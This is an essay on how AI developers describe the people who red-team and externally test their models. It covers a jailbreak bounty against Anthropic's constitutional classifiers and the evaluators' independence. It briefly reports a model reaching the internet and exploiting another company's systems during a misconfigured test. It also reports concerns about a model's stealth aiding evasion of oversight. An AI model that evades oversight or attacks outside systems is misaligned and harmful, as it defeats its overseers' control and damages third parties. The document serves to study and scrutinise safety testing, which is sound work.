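By autumn 2026, Anthropic was testing the chemical and biological abilities of some new Claude models without human experts. It reports on its Transparency Hub that it used only automated tests for Claude Haiku 5.5 because this small model is not at the frontier. Otherwise, it says, it would also have run "tests with human experts and participants".

This is a good disclosure because it states that there were no testers and explains why, so readers don't have to guess whether Anthropic left someone out. The reasoning also seems sound. Anthropic estimated that Haiku 5.5 was well below Claude Opus 5.5 in this area, and Opus 5.5, released in September, had not reached CB-2 either.

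Comparing new models with stronger ones makes the testers of the strongest models more important. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares that model with Fable 5 and concludes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it relies on a similar comparison with Opus 5.5. The conclusions about several later models may therefore depend on one group of experts who never saw them. If a developer describes that group poorly in the first card, every later release that depends on that card has the same gap.

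In other parts of the testing, an AI model acts as the tester. To check how Haiku 5.5 handles elections, Anthropic had a second model pose as a user and try, over several messages, to get Claude to break its rules. The simulated user followed instructions from "our policy experts", who therefore decided what it would try. The phrase indicates that they belong to Anthropic and work on policy, but not how many they are or whether any of them has run an election.

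### Outside organisations

Anthropic carried out most of the evaluations of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself. The outsiders who tested the model's alignment and its skill at cyberattacks were mainly organisations. UK AISI is named in the headings of four sections, which cover the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the strength of its cyber safeguards, its alignment, and how well an observer can monitor its reasoning. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a section on alignment. METR tested whether the model could speed up AI research, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own.

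The opening summary describes METR's testers as "AI safety researchers at METR". This brief description gives their employer and field, but not how many took part or what each of them knew. It is still more useful than the name "UK AISI" alone, which does not give a field.

Anthropic also discloses that its outside evaluators, like OpenAI's, tested different model versions. Some had versions trained to avoid harm, some had versions without that training, and some had both.

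Elsewhere, Anthropic lists its methods for finding and assessing risks. It names UK AISI, CAISI and METR under external evaluations, but refers only to "external subject matter experts" under expert consultations. Like the 14 experts OpenAI surveyed about its biology thresholds, these experts may have given advice without testing a model.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a relationship with the two government bodies that began with consultations and became an ongoing partnership, with access to systems at various stages of development. It credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. This is what the institutions can offer in general, and a particular test may have used only some of it.

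Organisations can also change their names, so someone counting those named in successive cards could easily count the same one three times. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and by October 2026 it had another new name, which Anthropic gave as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Some of the boldest claims about cyber ability do not depend on outside testers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it called them its strongest models in this area and cited internal evaluations, including ExploitBench, the browser-flaw benchmark OpenAI used on Astra. Testers' backgrounds matter less for such automated tests than for a negative result, such as Anthropic's finding that Fable 5's cyber safeguards are extremely hard to break.

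### How Anthropic recruited 405 people to attack a safeguard

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attempt in detail. Constitutional classifiers are separate AI models that screen a user's questions and the main model's answers against a written list of what to allow and block. The researchers built a prototype to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then invited the public to break it in a bug bounty run with HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes.

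Participants received ten questions that the system was supposed to refuse. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in the field. They had more help than a real attacker would have, because the researchers told them how the system was built and, after a first submission, let them learn which answers had qualified and try once more.

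#### Choosing among 800 applicants

Most participants responded to an announcement on Anthropic's website. The application asked about their jailbreaking experience and included some open-ended questions. Sharma and colleagues report 800 applications and 405 invitations, six of which went to people recruited in other ways, so about half of the applicants were invited.

In the body of the paper, the researchers say they chose people for their availability, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. According to an appendix, Claude 3 Opus scored applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the researchers admitted the applicants with the highest scores.

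Using a model to sort 800 applications saves time and gives every applicant the same questions and the same grader. It also favors people who write well about jailbreaking, who are not necessarily good at doing it. The appendix shows how the invited applicants scored but does not compare those scores with their later results, a comparison that would have shown whether the model had picked good attackers.

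The ethics score screens out the people the safeguard is meant to stop, because an organiser can't responsibly give a weapons-related task to anyone who seems to want the answers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers represent only some of the possible adversaries, and they published the selection criteria, so readers can see which ones are probably missing.

Applicants placed themselves in one of three experience categories: newcomers, part-timers and hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had jailbroken a model before. The group included academic researchers, professors, red-teaming contractors and people described in the paper as "motivated newcomers". The paper's account of recruitment does not give their employers, countries or scientific fields, so readers can't tell how many knew any biology or chemistry. Scientific knowledge mattered less here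 than in the expert panels, because an AI grader compared each answer with those of an unprotected model, but a biologist might still have thought of ways to ask that a programmer would not.

#### How many took part

Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people, or 45% of those invited, were active testers. They counted someone as active after at least 15 queries and at least three blocked attempts. A determined person could meet both thresholds in one evening, so the 183 could include some who hardly tried. The three-block requirement would also exclude an attacker whom the system never caught, though the results give no reason to think there was one.

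The researchers estimated working time from the system's logs. They divided the programme into short intervals, counted those in which each person sent a query, and multiplied by the length of an interval. To choose the length, they asked participants how long they had worked, and 69 replied. They paid $50 for each reply whatever the answer, so nobody had a financial reason to exaggerate. The estimate was about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

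The paper's title and abstract give the total as "thousands of hours" and "over 3,000 estimated hours", which is close to the bottom of the interval. This is cautious, particularly as the researchers warn that people may overestimate their own hours. Dividing the central estimate by the 183 active people gives about 26 hours each. The true average is probably a little lower, because people who did not count as active logged some of the hours.

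The paper does not show how the work was divided, so readers can't calculate an effective number of testers. If participation was as uneven as in Anthropic's earlier crowd, a few dozen people may have done most of the searching. Still, 183 is far more useful than 405, the number that might have appeared in a less careful document.

#### What they earned

The programme offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered, and paid out $95,000 in total. That averages about $20 per estimated hour, but most of the money depended on success, so each tester's pay was uncertain. The security professionals for whom Gray Swan wrote its instructions received $200 an hour regardless of what they found. A skilled person with other work available might have found Anthropic's terms too risky, while a hobbyist might have enjoyed the chance of a prize.

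Participants submitted 113 reports. The researchers removed those that were irrelevant or out of date and analysed the remaining 85. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, participants got answers to at most six questions, even across several reports. One submission that had seemed to succeed completely depended on a fault in how the researchers had installed the system.

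Sharma and colleagues found that the more successful participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the safeguard. Testers had again done what the organiser paid for. A report qualified for payment on a question once the answer contained half the detail, so participants had little reason to seek more, and the researchers concede that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The negative result is persuasive evidence of what roughly 180 volunteers could do in 26 hours each for uncertain pay, but it is less persuasive about what a well-funded team could do in a year.

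This paper gives a detailed account of only one campaign. In a footnote, the researchers mention that they had evaluated an earlier form of the safeguard through partnerships with "external organizations and individuals", but they give no names, numbers or fields for these testers. The system cards describe their expert panels in much the same way.

### What reaches the system cards

In the biology chapter of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic lists "a bug bounty program and threat intelligence" among the protections against misuse, but does not give the participants, hours or selection method there. It gives more detail on testing of the cyber safeguards, with separate sections on UK AISI, an external bug bounty, internal red-teaming and additional external testers. These sections show that several different groups tried to break the safeguards.

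The classifier paper supplies the kind of detail that the card's biology chapter omits. This division makes sense because other researchers need to be able to judge a paper's method, while a card has to explain a decision about a model, and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card is already more than 300 pages long. If a safeguard stayed the same from one model to the next, each card would only need to cite a single account of the people who had attacked that safeguard.

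The prototype that the 183 people attacked refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and evaluated it with automated attacks and prompts from the bounty. They note that the bounty prompts may not be a fair test, because nobody had designed them to beat the new system.

Fable 5 then came out with more new classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. The 2025 paper describes its testers very well, but they attacked a different system, so it doesn't identify who tested these classifiers.

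## What have Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama documents said about their testers?

Google and Meta both published tester headcounts with early models. Google reported that 164 of its employees had tested Gemini Advanced, a chat product, and Meta reported that over 350 people had taken part in red-teaming Llama 2. Google has been slower to identify Gemini's outside testers. The information it has disclosed about them is spread across model cards, technical reports, safety reports and announcements, so anyone who reads only a model's card may miss most of it.

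### The testers of Gemini 1.0

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first generation of Gemini models, covers tests by several groups of people. The tests were of Gemini Ultra, the most capable model, and Gemini Advanced, which gave users access to Ultra.

| Group | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External groups, Ultra | "A small set" of groups | Autonomous replication; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; societal risks | Outside Google, unnamed | For their expertise |
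| Adversary simulations, Ultra | Not given | "In-house expertise" and "external experts" | Google and unnamed outsiders | Not given |
| Structured red-teaming, Ultra | Not given | Lived experience, fact-checking, medicine | Not given | Not given |
| Red-teaming, Advanced | 164 | Specialists "in multiple domains" | Google: 65 offices, 24 countries | From staff, with training |
| Security testing, Advanced | Not given | Security | External, unnamed | Through a partner agency |
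| Priority User Program, Advanced | 120 | Power users, influencers and "thought-leaders" | Not given | Not given |
| Power users, Advanced | 50 | Power users | Not given | Through an outside vendor |

The 170 people in the last two rows are the only outsiders with a headcount. Those in the Priority User Program commented on the product's tone, coding and accuracy as well as its safety, and Google does not describe them as attacking it. Google says only that the other 50 tested "a range of areas". It gives no number for the outsiders whose work came closest to red-teaming.

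The 164 employees submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations, an average of between eight and nine each, compared with 37 dialogues each in the STAR study. Staff in 24 countries could notice what would cause offence in each of them, but few can have spent long on any one line of attack. Google recruited these testers partly from its Principles Pioneers, a network of more than 1,000 employees who represent 39 countries and regions and over 85 languages. Those larger figures describe the whole network rather than the 164 testers.

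Google also asked staff to use the product before customers did, a practice known as dogfooding. Tens of thousands of them produced 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours. Most of this was presumably ordinary use, and Google collected only about 190 survey responses and 11 interviews from it.

Google's descriptions differ on whether the outsiders count as red-teamers. Google defines red-teaming as the work of "specialist internal teams", but also reports that the external groups did "unstructured red teaming". Outside experts also helped with its adversary simulations, in which a team plays a particular kind of attacker.

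Google describes these simulated attackers in more detail than the testers who played them. They ranged from a determined person who would spend several hours on an attack but lacked advanced skill in coding or writing prompts, to attackers who could fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes). In the simulations, early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks and answered requests that promoted violence and self-harm.

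As with GPT-4, the testers' credentials matter more for reassuring results than for failures like these. In the same report, domain experts judged the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions on each of biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated how accurate each answer was and how much a non-expert could do with it. Google concluded, partly from these ratings, that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm. It does not report the experts' number or fields, so one physicist might have rated all 50 nuclear answers.

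### External groups without names

Google gives a fairly good account of the terms on which the external groups tested Gemini Ultra. It gave them guidance on scope, but each group designed its own tests and wrote its own report. They had "black-box" access to a December 2023 version of the model, meaning that they could send it requests but not examine its inner workings. Google left its safety filters on for most of this testing to reproduce what a user would experience, though groups that connected through the programming interface could turn some filters down. The results would therefore be better evidence about the protected product than about what the model could do for someone who got past the filters.

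Google promised to publish key findings from external evaluations in later reports, but this one contains none from the external groups. Readers also can't ask the groups what they found, because Google doesn't name them.

By July 2025, when the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) appeared, Google called this work the External Safety Testing Program and disclosed a little more about who took part. The groups "included civil society and commercial organizations", which leaves room for others, such as universities or government institutes. Some groups attacked the model by hand and described what they found, while others built automated tests and produced statistics. They gave Google their analyses, their prompts and the model's responses, so Google could say which group found what. The report doesn't name the groups, so readers can't trace any finding to the organisation responsible for it.

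Google told the groups to develop their own methods and to work independently of its internal evaluations. This is a sensible way to find problems that Google has overlooked. It also makes a description of the testers more useful, because readers can't infer an outside group's methods from Google's.

Both Gemini reports give the length of the testing only as "a number of weeks". Developers can give a narrower range. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), in its entry on OpenAI, puts the longest continuous access for an outside evaluator at more than two weeks and no more than three.

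#### Which models outsiders test

Google is clearer about which models the programme covers. It generally reserves external testing for the most capable Gemini models with the largest jumps in ability. At the time of the 2.5 report, these were only 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Google states that outsiders had not tested its faster, cheaper Flash models, which is as useful to readers as Anthropic's similar statement about Claude Haiku 5.5.

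The rule is harder to apply to the models of 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 13 Gemini cards dated between those for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 4 Argon in October, all for Flash, audio or image models. If Google applied the rule by product line, outsiders may have tested none of them. But the rule refers to capability, so a Flash model more capable than the previous Pro model would seem to qualify. Google could resolve this by stating in each card whether outsiders tested the model.

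### How the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed

The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that readers can infer little when a document doesn't mention outside testers. In early April 2025, people could already use the model, but it had no card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". For Gemini 1.0, Google had defined assurance evaluations as those done by a group outside the team that developed the model. Such a group is not necessarily independent of Google.

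According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had been involved. On April 16 Google published a card that did not mention external testing. On April 28 it revised the card to mention "third party external testers", without identifying them. During those 12 days, a careful reader of the card could have concluded that nobody outside Google had tested the model. PauseAI was criticizing Google, but the dates and wording are easy to check.

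Google told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". This avoids repetition, but readers must look for facts about the testers in a document that may appear months after the model or describe a different version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card links to passages in the report on Gemini 1.5, two generations earlier.

For the Gemini 2.5 report, the external groups tested a version called "Preview 05-06". If that label refers to May 6, Google had already opened an earlier preview to the public, so the groups' findings on this version came too late to affect that first release. Google says outsiders also tested early versions, but the report's description of testers' access is about the later one.

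### Gemini 3: names in the announcement

Google published its safety information on Gemini 3 Pro in several documents in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) provides what the company calls "essential information", and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* counts a methodology supplement as a third part of the public case for the model. Google DeepMind explains on its *Frontier safety* page that the safety reports contain the full results and the model cards summarise them.

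The names of outside testers came from other sources. On the day Gemini 3 launched, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that third parties "such as Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode" had tested it. In a blog post that December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three "and more" as partners in testing its models, so Google was evidently free to name at least these three.

A commenter on the newsletter thezvi, which reviews AI developers' safety documents, called it "disappointing how little we know about external testing" and asked why Google had not named the institutions. The commenter argued that a named tester could confirm the basic facts in Google's account at the time of release and say that it had no grave objection, even if its own report would take longer. The three names in the announcement partly meet this request, since a journalist could contact Apollo Research,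 for example.

But the names are not linked to any findings. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in GPT-5.5 and may have done the same for Gemini 3, but the Gemini 3 announcement does not say what each of the three organisations tested. Phrases like "such as" and "and more" also make it impossible to count the outside testers. Readers who want to know which outsiders examined the risk of biological weapons have to guess, because the testers are named in one place and the risk is discussed in another.

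Biology is also where testers' experience would matter most. In *Gemini 3*, thezvi argues that Google's reassurance depends on the model lacking tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and seldom write down. thezvi doubts that Google has a good plan for noticing when a model begins to supply it. If this reading is correct, the most useful judges would be people who had done the laboratory work themselves. A specialist who knew the subject only from the literature might not notice that a model had left out a crucial step, or had supplied it for the first time.

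### Gemini 4 Argon: a short card and a long report

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and at first offered it only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. The gap in length between card and safety report had grown by then. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, gives the card's length as 14 pages and the report's as 217. In the card, Google mentions both human and automated red-teaming and states that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds". A reader can't learn anything from that statement without knowing what the thresholds were and how hard the red-teamers tried to make the model miss them.

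Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats outside testing as a regular part of the assessment. It has a general section headed "Independent External Safety Testing", and sections with the same heading in the chapters on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. In each case the next section begins on the following page, so the four together take up only a few of the report's 217 pages, but that is enough space to give the testers' number, fields and employers.

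Google gives "Working with Other Third Parties" its own heading. This is useful because a company can work with outsiders in many ways without having them test the model independently, such as asking them for advice or buying test questions from them.

The assessment of whether Argon could escape human control has no section headed external testing, although this was one of the areas where Google was least sure of the model. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching a threshold for stealth and awareness of its own situation, which might help a model evade oversight. It had similar doubts about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and both of those chapters have an external testing section. Outsiders may have contributed to the work on control under another heading, but a reader would have to search for them.

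A government body may also have had early access to Argon. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google saying it was "actively engaged" in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. This is more than Google would tell Fortune about government testers in 2025. However, in the quoted statement Google does not name the agency or describe any tests or results, and access alone would not show that the agency tested the model. Google also mentions feedback from "early testers", but they appear to be early users, like OpenAI's early-access partners, and should not be counted as red-teamers.

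Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's own rules for severe risks, calls for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". This leaves Google free to decide when outsiders take part, so the external sections in the Argon report reflect a choice it could make differently for its next model.

### Llama 2: over 350 people

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied the models, reports that over 350 people took part in red-teaming, drawn from employees, contract workers and external vendors. They included experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation on social media, law, policy, civil rights, ethics, software engineering, machine learning, responsible AI and creative writing.

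Few developers have described how their red-teamers were employed even this precisely. But because one total covers all three types, readers can't tell how many were employees and how many were outsiders. The mix matters because an employee knows the product but may hesitate to embarrass colleagues, while a vendor's staff may know less about the product but more about attacking software.

Much of the list covers problems that social media companies face, such as misinformation and election interference, which suggests that Meta was worried about these. The creative writers were probably good at jailbreaking, since many jailbreaks put a harmful request inside a story. The list has no natural scientists. It may be incomplete, since Meta introduces it with "including", but the figure of 350 is not evidence that chemists or biologists had examined the models.

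*Llama 2* describes over 350 testers, some of whom were experts. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of research, wrongly describes them as "a diverse group of 350 experts", so someone who read only the survey would think that every tester was a specialist.

#### Violations per person per hour

Meta also reported a measure that takes the testers' effort into account. It called this measure robustness and wrote it as the Greek letter gamma:

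*γ* = *V* / (*P* × *H*)

Here *V* is the number of prompts that made the model break the rules, *P* the number of people and *H* the hours each of them worked. Despite the name, a lower value means a more robust model. Over several rounds of testing and improvement, *γ* fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The average time a tester needed to write a successful prompt therefore rose from about 33 minutes to about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

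This is more informative than a count of successes, which would rise if Meta hired more testers. But *γ* still depends on who the testers are. If those in the last round were half as good at attacking models as those in the first, the fourfold fall in *γ* would reflect only a twofold improvement in the model. If the same people returned with more practice, the model would have improved more than fourfold. *γ* could also fall because testers had used up their best ideas, even if the model stayed the same.

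Meta must have known the number of testers and their hours for each exercise, since it needed both to calculate *γ*. If it published those figures with *γ*, along with the number of testers who returned from one round to the next, readers could judge how much of the fall in *γ* to attribute to the model.

A second measure depends less on the testers' skill. Meta retried the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise on each new candidate model, and on average 90% of them no longer worked. This measures whether Meta had fixed known problems, while *γ* measures how easily people could find new ones. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked every verified jailbreak also concerned known attacks, and the account of those tests includes no measure like *γ*.

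### Llama 3 and the people in uplift studies

For Llama 3, Meta ran an uplift study, like Anthropic's later trials for Mythos 5, to see whether the model would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six-hour scenarios in which teams of two wrote fictitious attack plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, with tools that let it search the web, run programs and consult hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in these weapons helped design the study and check its results. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk from releasing the models to be low.

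The people in these teams were participants in an uplift study, which measures the difference between two groups attempting a task. They were not red-teamers in the sense that matters for a system card, because red-teamers try to make the model fail and produce a list of failures. A participant in an uplift study may never try to get past a refusal, since it may be quicker to look up the answer online.

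The two jobs also call for different people. For red-teaming, a developer wants the most skilled attackers it can get, because a weak team will miss problems. For an uplift study, it wants people who resemble those it fears will misuse the model, who are often novices. An experienced virologist would be very useful on a red team but could spoil an uplift study, since she might write a good plan without any help. Testers with "no scientific training" would therefore be a worrying choice for testing biological safeguards, but may be exactly right for an uplift study.

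*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of several models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, classed all 57 of its participants as novices because they reported no real background in biology. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and completed multiple written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other 47 had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program, and typically completed one task each. Because the study describes the two groups separately, readers can see that the total is a poor guide to how many people produced any one result.

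#### Two meanings of "red team"

Some of the confusion comes from the research literature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews earlier studies and includes a table with a column for "red teamer expertise". The entries include undergraduates with no scientific training who had used chatbots in a classroom exercise, working in three groups of three or four. Another study in the table, by Mouton and others, has "red-team study" in its title and had 45 participants with varying knowledge of biology and language models.

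The participants in such studies can properly be called a red team, since they play a group of terrorists who use the model as a tool against an imaginary public. In most of the testing that system cards call red-teaming, however, the target is the model itself. Adding the two kinds of red-teamer together therefore combines people who were attacking different things.

Studies may also differ in what they count. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies in a table whose sample sizes refer to "human participants or red teams". Its own study had 527 red teams, and 67 subject-matter experts evaluated their work without knowing which teams had used a model. OpenAI's 2024 study had 100 participants, half experts and half students, and an Anthropic laboratory study had eight. Because the first figure counts teams rather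 than people, the studies differ in size even more than these figures show.

The people the Gemini 1.0 models tried to persuade or deceive in one-to-one conversations belong in neither group, and neither do the participants in OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's voice.

#### What a finding of no uplift can rule out

The size of an uplift study affects its conclusion in a way that can be calculated. Suppose there are *n* teams with the model and *n* teams without it. The smallest true difference that the study would detect four times out of five, using the usual 5% test of significance, is approximately:

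*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

The difference *d* is measured in standard deviations, which describe the typical spread of the teams' scores. With ten teams on each side, *d* is about 1.25. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team with the model would have to outperform nearly 90% of the teams without it for the study to detect the difference reliably. With 50 teams on each side, *d* falls to 0.56, and the average team with the model would have to outperform about 71% of those without it.

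Each team in Meta's study had two people, so ten teams on each side would mean 40 people, and 50 would mean 200. Each pair wrote one plan and received one score, so counting people instead of teams would make the sample look twice as large as it was.

Meta followed good practice by doing a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample is needed to detect an effect of a given size. It reports that its sample was sufficient, but that depends on how small an effect the researchers wanted to detect, and a small uplift might still matter where the weapon could kill thousands of people. Meta also found no significant uplift when it analyzed two sizes of the model separately, or chemical and biological scenarios separately. These checks are weaker than the main one because each has fewer teams.

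The participants' expertise matters here too, though for a different reason than in red-teaming. If they were complete beginners, the study would show little about how much Llama 3 could help a trained chemist. Having weapons experts check the results doesn't remove this limit, because they were judging what the participants had written.

### From Llama to Muse

The Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers were long accounts for other researchers. For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta published a model card that Fortune described as similar in length and detail to Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI safety experts criticised both cards. Any comparison between Meta's Llama and Muse documents therefore depends on which Llama version is used.

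Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and told Fortune (2026) that it had evaluated the model extensively under an updated safety framework. In a post about that framework, Meta promised a new document, the Safety & Preparedness Report, which would cover risk assessments, evaluation results, the reasons for releasing a model, and remaining limitations. Meta also said it would share how it had tested and where its evaluations had fallen short, but it did not mention disclosing who had done the testing.

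Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated April 28, 20 days after the model's launch. It lists two groups of Meta staff as authors, the "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the "AI Security Team", and names an employee as a contact. The author list doesn't show how large the teams are, what fields their members work in, or whether others did some of the testing.

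In the same document, Meta mentions "external evaluations" that used publicly available materials. "External" may mean that outsiders created the tests, not that outsiders ran them. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes one outside test applied to Muse Spark, PropensityBench, which gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and records whether it chooses to use them. Furong Huang, an associate professor at the university, co-led the work. Her team's expertise is good evidence of the test's quality, but a developer can run another group's benchmark with its own staff, so creating the test does not by itself make the university an external tester.

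Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026) concludes that the new version poses no new kinds of risk and that the safeguards for Muse Spark are adequate for it. Its evidence includes benchmarks on which the model refuses to help with hazardous chemistry and biology. Because Meta relies partly on its assessment of Muse Spark, the later release depends partly on the people who tested the earlier one, as with Anthropic's comparisons between Claude models.

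Safeguard testers matter most in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026). Meta found that without safeguards the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold, though not for loss of control. It released the model because it had "validated" several layers of protection that reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Such validation means that attackers failed to defeat the protections, so its strength depends on their skill and effort, as it did for GPT-5.5.

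One of Meta's outside testers became publicly known because a test went wrong. In August 2026, OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, identified Irregular as a partner in the cybersecurity testing of Muse Spark 1.1. According to the entry, Irregular had misconfigured the test, and the model reached the internet and exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Irregular was an established evaluator that had also tested GPT-5.5 and Astra. Because even an established evaluator can make such a mistake, readers need to know how a particular test was run as well as who ran it.

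Meta did disclose more about some things when it moved to Muse. The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* places Muse Spark in a recent phase of reporting that is more explicit about risk thresholds, external evaluations and release decisions. Meta said it would add information about its tests and decisions, but it did not promise to report the testers' number, fields and terms of employment, as *Llama 2* had briefly done.

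Such a description is arguably more important now than it was for the Llama models, which Meta let people download. Anyone who doubted the 350 testers could run Llama 2 without any safeguards outside the model and attack it for as long as they liked, without Meta's permission. Meta released Muse Spark inside its own assistant, Meta AI, where outsiders can attack the model only together with its safeguards, and Meta can block their accounts. To learn how the model behaves without those safeguards, they have to rely on the people to whom Meta gave access.

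## How independent were the external testers, and can a reader tell?

When a developer lets an outsider test an unreleased model, it usually sets the terms. It may pay the tester, choose the subject of the test, limit what the tester can see and approve what the tester publishes. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR, for example, says it takes no payment for its evaluations, but when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions. A reader can't tell from the word "external" alone which of these terms applied.

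### Two evaluators of GPT-5

Irregular and METR both tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Irregular writes that OpenAI asked it to examine the model's skill at cyberattacks, and that it used its own set of challenges in areas such as network exploitation and finding vulnerabilities. For more detail it refers readers to four pages of the GPT-5 system card. Its account does not mention pay, staff numbers, time spent or any review by OpenAI. A reader would learn of that review only from OpenAI. The company's post on external testing lists Irregular's assessment and METR's report on GPT-5 among the work that evaluators published after OpenAI had checked it for confidentiality and accuracy.

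METR has been more open about its terms. Three months after the GPT-5 report, METR began its report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a "note on independence". It had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

METR (2026) repeated the note for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained what it meant in practice. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not judge the conclusions. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions, takeaways or tone. It was free to publish anything based only on information that was public by then, but OpenAI could legally have stopped it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

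The warning is useful because a right to block can influence a report even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator may leave out a sentence that the developer might block. METR says its conclusions were not affected in this way. There is no particular reason to doubt that, but readers have only METR's word for it, and they have no similar statement from Irregular.

METR also lists what OpenAI supplied: the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, a guide to setting it up as a coding agent, and answers to a questionnaire. The list lets a reader see what the evaluator could not have examined. METR itself thinks that testing a finished model before release can't establish whether models are learning to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring, because that would take deep access to internal systems.

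### Who pays?

OpenAI says it may compensate outside assessors by paying them directly, subsidising the cost of using the models (often with API credits), or both. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not accept compensation for its assessments, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for a model's use. Free tokens would count as compensation under OpenAI's description but evidently not under METR's. METR's usage is reasonable, since tokens can't be used to pay salaries, but a reader who saw only "no compensation" would not know that the developers had covered some of the costs.

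METR's funding comes from sources other than the developers whose models it tests. *Updates*, METR's index of its posts, reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much funding, METR could withstand losing a developer's goodwill, at least financially.

METR would find it harder to do without the access developers give it. It lists 15 model evaluation reports and marks 12 as partnerships with developers and three as having had "no company involvement". Those three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their models after release, as it says it occasionally does, but only the public versions.

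These statements are the closest thing to a conflict-of-interest policy in METR's account of its evaluations, and they are METR's own claims. They also cover only the organisation's income, not its staff, who might once have worked for a developer, own its shares or hope to be hired by it. Developers recruit from a small field, and some evaluators are attractive acquisitions. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of a later sale could matter far more to a company than a testing fee, and readers would not learn of it from a statement about fees.

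### Who chooses the testers?

Experts told Reuters they were concerned that OpenAI and Anthropic select their own evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, argued that without agreed standards, the labs' control of access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they must give something up in return for access.

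A reader can sometimes learn how often a developer has chosen the same evaluator more easily from the evaluator than from any single card. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments that it contributed to system cards or similar work. Twelve were of OpenAI models, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or roughly one every two months. Three were of Anthropic models and one was of Meta's Muse Spark. The list doesn't show whether Apollo was paid for any of them.

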